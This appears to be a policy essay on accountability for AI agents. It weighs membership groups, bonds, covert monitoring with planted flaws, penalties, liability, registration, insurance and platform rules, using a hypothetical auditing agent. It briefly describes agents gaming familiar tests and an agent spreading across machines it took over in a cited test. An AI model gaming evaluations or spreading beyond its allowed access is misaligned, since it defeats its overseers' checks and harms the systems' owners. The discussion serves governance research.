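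The scheme would prove to a membership group that somebody answers for Wren, but it might not reveal that the same person runs three other members or was expelled from the group last year. The reference number could solve this, because it stays the same whenever a person deals with the same service but differs between services. A group that received its own number for each applicant could recognise a returning offender without learning a name.

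Two groups would then hold different numbers for the same person, so they couldn't compare lists of expelled operators. A registry that held both numbers could disclose only whether any group has expelled an applicant, which would help groups warn one another without publishing names.

No identity check can stop an operator from paying somebody else to apply, a person whom He and colleagues call a straw principal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, worry about a market in which poor people sell their credentials to AI agents. Imperfect identity checks can still be useful, because the group can make returning expensive. If a front person costs $100, the test $800 and ten probationary reruns $400, coming back costs $1,300, and the operator has to find another $2,000 for a bond.

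### Can Wren do the work?

Wren's operator may offer past ratings instead of taking the group's test. *AgentReputation* gives an example of why the group should be cautious about these ratings. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. Another has completed only 30 security audits, 85% of them successfully according to expert reviewers. For a contract that protects $10 million, the proposed system ranks the second agent higher, because debugging is different work from auditing and automated tests are weaker evidence than expert review.

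The preference is sensible, but with only 30 audits, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. A group might count such a record towards a shorter probation but still give Wren the full test. The group should also write new test programs for each applicant, since an agent can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming good at the job.

### Watching without reading everything

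Once Wren is a member, it should sign a log of each job that records the version of the program it audited, its own configuration, the checks it ran and its report. He et al. point out that a system can ask for proof once per session, once per request or with every message. More frequent proof makes it easier to assign blame, but also to track the agent's activities. One signature per audit would probably be enough for Wren.

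The group can rerun a random sample of audits, but some customers won't let another auditor see their code. Reruns also reveal little when a program has no serious flaw, or when both auditors use the same model and miss the same flaw. So the group can also pose as a customer and submit programs with planted flaws.

Suppose it plants ten flawed programs a quarter among Wren's 150 real jobs. As before, a careful auditor finds 95% of flaws and a careless one finds 70%. The table shows how often each would face a hearing under three rules.

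| Missed flaws that trigger a hearing | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40% | 97% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 85% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 62% |

The strictest rule would flag 40% of careful members every quarter. Waiting for three misses is much fairer and would still catch about 85% of careless members within two quarters. Even so, if all forty members were careful, about two would face a hearing each year through bad luck. Three misses should therefore lead to a hearing, not automatic expulsion.

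The planted jobs cost $400 in computing each quarter, about 27% of Wren's $1,500 profit. The group could plant fewer after a good year. It should also accept reports from other members, giving more weight to those whose past reports have proved accurate.

### Crowd Guilds, a trial with human workers

*Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) built a group of this sort for people who do small paid tasks online. Software chose a random sample of each member's work, removed the name and sent it to a member one rank higher. Members didn't know which tasks would be reviewed or who would review them. The reviewer judged whether the work was below the member's rank, right for it, or good enough for one or two ranks higher.

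The average of a worker's last ten reviews determined promotion and demotion, so an old mistake eventually stopped counting. In the design, a 10% charge on members' earnings paid for the reviews. Members of every rank could review the reviews, to discourage senior members from marking unfairly.

The researchers recruited 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, and randomly divided them between the guild and a comparison group for two weeks. Workers in the comparison group also rated one another, but they never saw the ratings they received, and the ratings didn't affect anyone's rank. The researchers measured everyone's accuracy with tasks whose answers they already knew.

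The correlation between a worker's ratings and true accuracy was 0.36 in the guild and 0.18 in the comparison group, where it wasn't statistically significant. Guild members were also stricter, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the other group. Whiting and colleagues conclude that people rate colleagues more carefully when the ratings matter.

That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.36 means the ratings accounted for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. With so few workers, the gap between the two correlations could also be due to chance. A marketplace could use such ratings to decide whose work to check more closely, but shouldn't confiscate a bond because of them.

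Some workers distrusted the reviewers. One complained that people marked harshly to show they deserved their own rank. After two weeks, 151 of the 196 ranked workers were still at the lowest level and only two had reached the highest. Whiting and colleagues worry that a lasting guild might become an oligarchy.

Unlike an accountable membership group, the trial also had no procedure for expelling anyone and held no member responsible for another's mistakes. Its reviews were quick, because checking a small task often takes much less time than doing it. Rerunning one of Wren's audits, by contrast, takes as much computing as the original. A 10% charge would take $5 of the $10 profit on each job and pay for rerunning only one audit in eight.

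### From a bad result to a decision

Suppose Wren misses three planted flaws in its second quarter. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, draw on earlier research to divide accountability into three phases, which would work well for the hearing:

- **Information.** Wren's operator hands over the logs and explains what happened.
- **Debate.** The panel asks questions, and the operator can dispute the evidence or point to mitigating circumstances.
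- **Judgment.** The panel decides whether there was a breach and what should follow.

The group might find in the logs that the supplier updated Wren's model the day before the first miss. The operator may not have known, so the group should tell operators as soon as an agent's test results change sharply. The group could then rerun every new audit until the operator fixed the problem, which would protect customers without treating the operator as a cheat.

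Cranefield and Oren also list four remedies. For Wren, redress would mean repeating the audits it did after the update. Compensation would go to customers who had lost money. A sanction might be a reprimand. A guarantee against repetition might require the operator to keep the model version fixed and retake the test before changing it.

If the logs instead show that the operator secretly chose a cheaper model, the group should punish the operator as well as ban the configuration. In either case, appeals should go to someone outside the group.

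### Who should suffer, and how much?

A group needs penalties of different sizes, because members may hesitate to report a small mistake if the only penalty is expulsion. A public reprimand costs Wren's operator little unless customers read it. Halving Wren's work for a month costs the operator $250 in profit. Next, the group could take part of the $2,000 bond, and as a last step it could expel the operator.

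Leibo and colleagues compare two approaches to punishing agents. An individualist system punishes the offender and leaves similar agents alone. A relational system also gives lighter penalties to supervisors and colleagues who failed to prevent the harm. The table applies the relational approach to a case in which the operator secretly switched models and a customer lost $5,000.

| Who is affected | General penalty | What it could mean here |
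|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the harm | The most severe sanction | Expulsion of the operator, and loss of the $2,000 bond |
| Its supervisors | Less work or extra monitoring | Extra checks on the member that oversaw Wren's probation |
| Colleagues who failed to monitor it | Collective probation | Half their usual work for a month, costing about $250 each if they are as busy as Wren |
| Later agents from the same source | Closer scrutiny | Probation for any new agent from the same operator |
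| The organisation | Damage to its reputation | A public notice in the group's name |

Wren's bond pays the first $2,000 of the customer's loss. If the other 39 members share the remaining $3,000, each pays about $77.

The scheme is only a proposal, but its collective probation is fairer than ordinary joint liability in one way, because it applies only to colleagues who failed in a duty to monitor. The group would have to say in advance who had that duty, for instance by assigning three members to check Wren's work. The group should also spare any of them who reported a problem promptly.

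"Later agents from the same source" should be defined so that an expelled operator can't return with a copy of Wren, but a stranger who uses the same open model, and has done nothing wrong, can still join by passing the test. Subagents in He and colleagues' system can share their parent's key, so no one can tell from the records which agent made a mistake. The operator can still pay for the damage but may not know what to repair.

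### Making expulsion take effect

To expel Wren's operator, the group revokes the credentials of all the operator's agents. This works only if customers keep checking those credentials. A customer that verifies Wren's membership in January and never checks again could still be relying on it in June. If customers ask for fresh proof of membership with each audit, the expulsion takes effect at the next one.

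Leibo and colleagues suggest a much harsher measure, based on the medieval practice of outlawing offenders. Companies that supply models could check a list of sanctioned agents and refuse to serve any agent on it. Other agents that dealt with an outlaw could face penalties too. There are few major suppliers, so the measure might be very effective, although it wouldn't stop an operator who runs an open model on its own computers.

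A single group shouldn't be able to trigger such a ban. If the panel were wrong about Wren, Wren's operator would lose the group's customers and perhaps its whole business. Suppliers could reserve the ban for serious fraud that an outside body has confirmed.

### When forty members share one fault

The group also needs enough money to compensate customers. Suppose each of the forty members posts a $2,000 bond, which makes a fund of $80,000. Each member has a 1% chance every month of a failure that costs a customer $5,000. The expected loss is

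*40 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $2,000 a month*

or $50 per member. For Wren, that and the planted jobs come to about $183 a month, or $3.67 a job. Wren would have to charge roughly 7% more than an auditor outside the group to earn the same profit.

If failures are independent, the fund is very safe, since it can pay for 16 failures in full and the group should expect about five a year. Members would still need to top it up, because average losses of $2,000 a month would empty it in 40 months.

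Now suppose all forty members use the same model, which has a 1% monthly chance of developing a fault that makes them all fail. The expected loss is still $2,000 a month, so the members' contributions look sufficient. But when the fault appears, customers lose $200,000 and the fund can pay only 40% of that. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 11%.

Adding members makes the fund safer against separate failures but doesn't help with a shared one. The table assumes that nobody tops up the fund during the year.

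| Members | Fund | Chance that separate failures exceed the fund in a year | Share of losses covered if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | 8% | 40% |
| 40 | $80,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 40% |
| 400 | $800,000 | Practically zero | 40% |

The last column doesn't change because each new member brings $2,000 and adds $5,000 to the possible loss. If *B* is the bond, *L* the loss from one failure, and *s* the share of members that fail together, a full fund can pay everyone only when

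*s ≤ B/L*

Here *B/L* is 0.4, so no more than 16 of the forty members should depend on any one model. A limit of ten would be safer, because a shared failure would then cost $50,000 and leave $30,000 for other claims. The group could instead raise every bond to $5,000, but that would exclude more small operators.

A very small group can't rely on its fund even when its members fail independently, while a very large one is harder to watch and gives each member less reason to protect the shared name. Forty may be a reasonable size under these assumptions, but only if the members don't share the same weaknesses. Two models from different suppliers could still have a weakness in common, and members with different models could use the same faulty harness. The group should run the same planted programs through all its members' configurations and, when several tend to miss the same flaws, count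 them as one member. It could also stagger updates, so that no more than ten members adopt a new version before the group has checked their work.

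## Could liability, insurance or platform rules do the job instead?

Liability, insurance or platform rules could do the job for many agents. If victims can find an operator and the operator can pay, ordinary liability already gives the operator a reason to be careful, and a membership group mostly adds costs. Groups are more useful when operators have little money, bad work is hard to see, and other operators can spot it more cheaply than an insurer or a marketplace can.

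Four questions help compare the alternatives. When an agent does harm, does the arrangement identify who is responsible? Can that party pay? Does anyone notice the misconduct early? Does the arrangement protect third parties, who never chose the agent?

| Arrangement | Identifies who is responsible | Ensures they can pay | Sees misconduct early | Protects third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liability | If victims can trace the operator | No | No | Yes, if they can sue and win |
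| Compulsory registration | Yes, for agents that register | No | No | Gives them someone to sue |
| Licensing of agents | Yes | Only if the licence requires it | Before release, but not always after | Partly, by keeping bad agents out |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, as a condition of cover | Up to the policy limit | If the insurer inspects | Yes, if the policy covers them |
| Marketplace rules | Usually the account holder | Only with money the marketplace holds | Often | Rarely |
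| Checks before each act | If the agent is registered | No | Yes, for acts a program can judge | Partly, by blocking some harm |
| Membership group | If it checks operators | Up to the members' bonds | If members inspect | Only if its rules promise to |

### Suing the operator

Liability law can protect people who never agreed to deal with an agent, without requiring a new institution. Courts and tribunals already have some experience with automated systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

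The law is less clear when an agent does something nobody asked for. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. According to Blycha and colleagues, the legal scholar Noam Kolt has noted that under American law, an operator's liability for an agent's wrongs can depend on how much the operator controls the agent, so operators may be able to avoid liability by controlling their agents less.

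Even clear rules don't help if the operator has no money. Suppose an agent installs software updates for clinics. Each year it has a 5% chance of a failure that costs patients and clinics $500,000. Extra testing would cost the operator $10,000 a year and cut that chance to 1%, preventing an average of $20,000 of harm. If *A* is the amount a court could seize from the operator and *q* is the chance that victims trace it and win, testing pays for the operator when

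*q* × 0.04 × (the smaller of *A* and $500,000) ≥ $10,000

| What a court could seize | Operator's average saving if victims always win | Saving if they win half the time | Share of the loss that a win recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 20% |
| $20,000 | $800 | $400 | 4% |

Only the operator with $500,000 has a reason to test, and if victims win half their cases, testing only breaks even for that operator. The economist Steven Shavell formalised this "judgment-proof problem", and Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* applies it to agents with no operator that a court can reach. The operator might be dead, live outside the court's jurisdiction, or hide behind a company with no assets.

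### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. People would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret cryptographic key, and anything signed with that key would legally be the A-corp's act. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as inspecting a network without changing it or spending up to $100. Customers could check these permissions in a public registry within milliseconds. The A-corp couldn't escape blame by arguing that a subagent had disobeyed, because the law wouldn't recognise the subagent as a separate party.

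This would link each act to a human owner, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which identifies the agent, or cluster of agents, whose goals led to the act. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. Copies of an agent could pose the same problem.

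The A-corp is meant to solve this without counting agents. Agents need money to buy computing, so a manager would have reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. This is a theory about how agents would behave, and the experiments described earlier give little sign that penalties reform agents. But an A-corp would still be useful if only its human owner responded to penalties.

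An A-corp's internal structure is much like a membership group's. Its manager admits agents, limits and monitors them, and can revoke their permissions, and the agents all depend on the same money. But an A-corp is a firm, because a single owner or set of owners answers for all its agents. Other A-corps lose nothing when it does harm, so they have no reason to inspect it. Each of our forty auditors could be an A-corp and still join a group with the other thirty-nine. The group would then no longer need to find out who answers for each member, but it would still need to inspect them.

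The main gap is that an A-corp may have too little money to compensate victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put in. That would encourage people to form A-corps, but an A-corp with $20,000 would have as little reason to test as the poorest operator in the table. Courts could make owners pay personally if the A-corp had too little capital or concealed a fraud, but victims would have to win that argument too. A compulsory bond or insurance policy would be more reliable. Pearson adds that an agent might act outside its A-corp, spread its business over several, or leak its key so that a signature no longer showed who had acted.

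### Why registration would probably have to be compulsory

Many customers would prefer to deal with an A-corp, since they could sue it. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary adoption still wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its registration. Some agents will present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity. Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and they may avoid blame for what they didn't know.

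They therefore propose requiring agents that take significant actions to register, and requiring businesses to check that they have, much as banks must verify their customers. A business that didn't check could share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

The same four problems would limit a voluntary membership group. It could help customers who look for careful agents, but the worst operators and many of the agents that harm strangers would stay outside it.

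Blycha and colleagues also want registered agents and businesses to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An organisation can adopt this rule on its own, and the rule becomes more powerful as others join. Pearson describes a similar idea from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which every port may turn away.

Refusal by registered businesses would hinder agents with no operator, but it wouldn't stop agents that need nothing from those businesses. An agent that could take over other people's machines, for example, wouldn't need to buy computing. In a simplified Anthropic test that made breaking into computers trivially easy, an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials.

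Registration also wouldn't ensure that victims get paid. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the middle one records its function and responsible operator in return for some legal protection, and the highest adds a bond and a way to settle disputes. Small operators could register affordably at a lower level, while customers with more at stake could insist on the highest.

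### Licensing agents, or the people who build them

A regulator could go further and keep an agent off the market until it passes a test. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might need special training for fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, and that some might have to use only approved platforms. This protects third parties most directly, because a dangerous agent that never gets a licence can't legally operate where it could hurt them.

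Like a group's admission test, though, a licence can go out of date or keep out small developers. Someone would have to keep checking licensed agents, and Hadfield and Koh leave open whether a public or private body should do this. They also ask how long records of misconduct should last. If records were permanent, one accident might ruin an agent, or all the business might go to a few agents with long histories. If records were weak, agents could erase or fake their past.

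The legal scholar Sharma would instead require AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, follow binding technical and ethical standards, and answer to professional tribunals that could end their careers. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested them, and judged none ready for use on patients, although some hospitals were already using them.

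Engineers can prevent faults that no customer could detect, and a licence might help them refuse an employer's order to release a product too early. Nobody can copy an engineer or relaunch one under a new name, as they can an agent. But an engineer has little control over an operator who later changes the agent's instructions, and usually couldn't pay for a large loss. Licensing tribunals would also face the same problems as lawyers' disciplinary bodies, which mostly wait for complaints. Licensing engineers would therefore work better against faults in the underlying model or product than against careless work by a particular operator's agent.

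### Checking each act before it happens

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with constraints built into protocols. Blycha and colleagues offer a detailed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register each agent to a person or company and attach a contract that software can read. A program would compare each proposed act with the contract, then allow the act, block it, or refer it to a human. When agents from two organisations dealt with each other, each side's program would check the agreed terms.

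If the clinics' contract required a successful test before each update, the program could block an update that had no test result. That protects patients even if the operator is poor or doesn't care about its reputation. It also works as fast as the agent does, while a court might take years.

The program can enforce a rule only if somebody has written it down and the program can check compliance. It could confirm that a test took place but might not detect that the test was useless. Humans may also approve acts referred to them without thinking. Strangers who suffer harm would still depend mainly on ordinary liability law.

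Blycha and colleagues were running simulations but had no results yet, so the size of any benefit is unknown. They want a registry independent of everyone who builds or runs agents, but the company Nooriam, which developed the design's two open protocols, currently oversees their specification and certification.

### Can premiums do the monitoring?

An insurer can pay victims when an operator can't, and can charge careful operators less. In the clinic example, average losses are $5,000 a year with testing and $25,000 without. If an insurer could see which operators tested and set premiums equal to average losses, an operator would save $20,000 in premiums by spending $10,000 on testing. Even an operator with few assets would then have a reason to test.

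But an operator might not buy insurance voluntarily. An uninsured operator with $100,000 that skips testing loses an average of only $5,000 a year, while testing and insurance together cost $15,000. Insurance would therefore have to be compulsory. Pearson suggests that agents might need it before they could buy computing.

Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't see who tests. A policy that covers the whole loss at a fixed premium removes even the rich operator's reason to test, so nobody tests and the premium settles at $25,000. Making the operator pay the first $250,000 of any loss would restore the incentive, but small operators don't have that much money.

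An insurer can learn little from past claims about which operators are careful. After five years, 95% of careful operators would have had no failure, but so would 77% of careless ones. If an operator could also drop its claims history by starting again under a new name, as Pearson fears, its premium would never reflect how careful it is. To charge the right price, the insurer has to know who the operator is and inspect its work.

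### A guaranty fund for the largest developers

Some losses could exceed both an operator's assets and its insurance. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one of the most advanced AI companies causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should have to cover the rest. The proposal follows the model of American state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

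Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, perhaps judged by its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. For example, suppose a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the responsible company can pay only $40 billion. If three other companies have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would split the remaining $60 billion into shares of $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

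Friedman expects the companies to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and agreeing on outside audits. They might also set up mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done, with better cover for members that take more precautions. The responsible company would normally have to use up its own money first, to limit careless risk-taking.

This would be a compulsory group whose members share financial exposure but can't choose or expel one another. A company that thought a rival reckless could only press it to change. Joint liability made Philippine borrowers watch each other more without clearly improving repayment, so extra monitoring among companies might not prevent many failures. The fund would still leave victims better compensated, but it would apply only after a court or another process had found a company liable, and it wouldn't cover a small operator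 that misused a sound model. The law might also need an antitrust exemption so that competitors could cooperate on safety, which they could use to hide collusion on other matters.

### What a marketplace can and can't do

A marketplace can monitor many transactions at once, withhold payment and suspend an agent within seconds. On Moltbook, the platform's limits changed agents' behavior far more clearly than other agents' reactions did.

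Platforms that act quickly also make mistakes, though. Suppose 50 of a marketplace's 1,000 agents cheat, and an automatic check flags 80% of the cheats and 2% of the honest agents. If the marketplace suspended every flagged agent, it would suspend 40 cheats and 19 honest agents, so almost a third of the suspensions would be mistakes. It could instead delay flagged agents' payments while someone reviewed each case, which would do less harm than suspending them immediately.

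Gatekeepers can also exclude whole categories of agents. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer authorised, or decide who is liable when something goes wrong. The ban may be sensible for a bank, but it excludes careful agents along with careless ones. A membership group that could resolve these problems might persuade banks to admit its members.

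A marketplace's owner also has its own interests, so it might tolerate a seller that brings in large fees or exclude one that competes with the owner's agents. An operator that depends on one marketplace for most of its income needs a way to appeal to someone outside that marketplace. People who never use the marketplace get little protection, because it has no duty to them unless the law or its own rules create one.

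### When is a group worth adding?

In the clinic example, a group is useful if it can inspect operators more cheaply than their insurer can. Suppose insurance is compulsory and a proper inspection of one operator would cost the insurer $12,000 a year, while other operators of similar agents could do it for $3,000.

| Operator's choice | Testing | Inspection | Premium | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
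| Skip testing | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Test, and let the insurer inspect | $10,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $27,000 |
| Test, and let a group inspect | $10,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 |

Testing is worthwhile for the operator only because the group's inspection is cheaper. If the insurer could inspect for $3,000 itself, it wouldn't need the group. The insurer would also have to keep members from approving one another's bad work to get lower premiums. It could reinspect a few members itself and make the group's own fund pay the first part of any claim. The insurer of American nuclear plants already relies on INPO's inspections in a similar way.

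A group adds nothing to this incentive if the operator is a large hospital company that victims can easily identify and sue, that can pay the whole $500,000, and whose failures are obvious at once. The company already saves $20,000 a year in compensation by spending $10,000 on testing. Joining a group with thirty-nine operators it doesn't know would add fees and expose it to their mistakes. If the group fined it $500,000 on top of full compensation, the company would have a reason to spend up to $40,000 a year to prevent $20,000 of harm.

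Registration and insurance could be compulsory for agents that might seriously harm third parties, while group membership stayed optional. Operators would join a group if membership lowered their premiums by more than it cost, and could leave one that overcharged. A small developer whom every group rejected could still pay an insurer for an inspection. The system would depend less on expulsion, because an expelled operator would still have to carry insurance, and its premium would rise if the insurer learned why it had been expelled.

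Compulsory membership is easier to justify when a single failure could cost more than any operator or insurer can pay, and when only other operators know enough to inspect the work. Making membership compulsory would in effect turn the group into a licensing board, which would need the same kind of outside supervision as North Carolina's dental board. Compulsory membership would be hard to justify for routine code audits, where most losses are small and customers can choose whom to hire.
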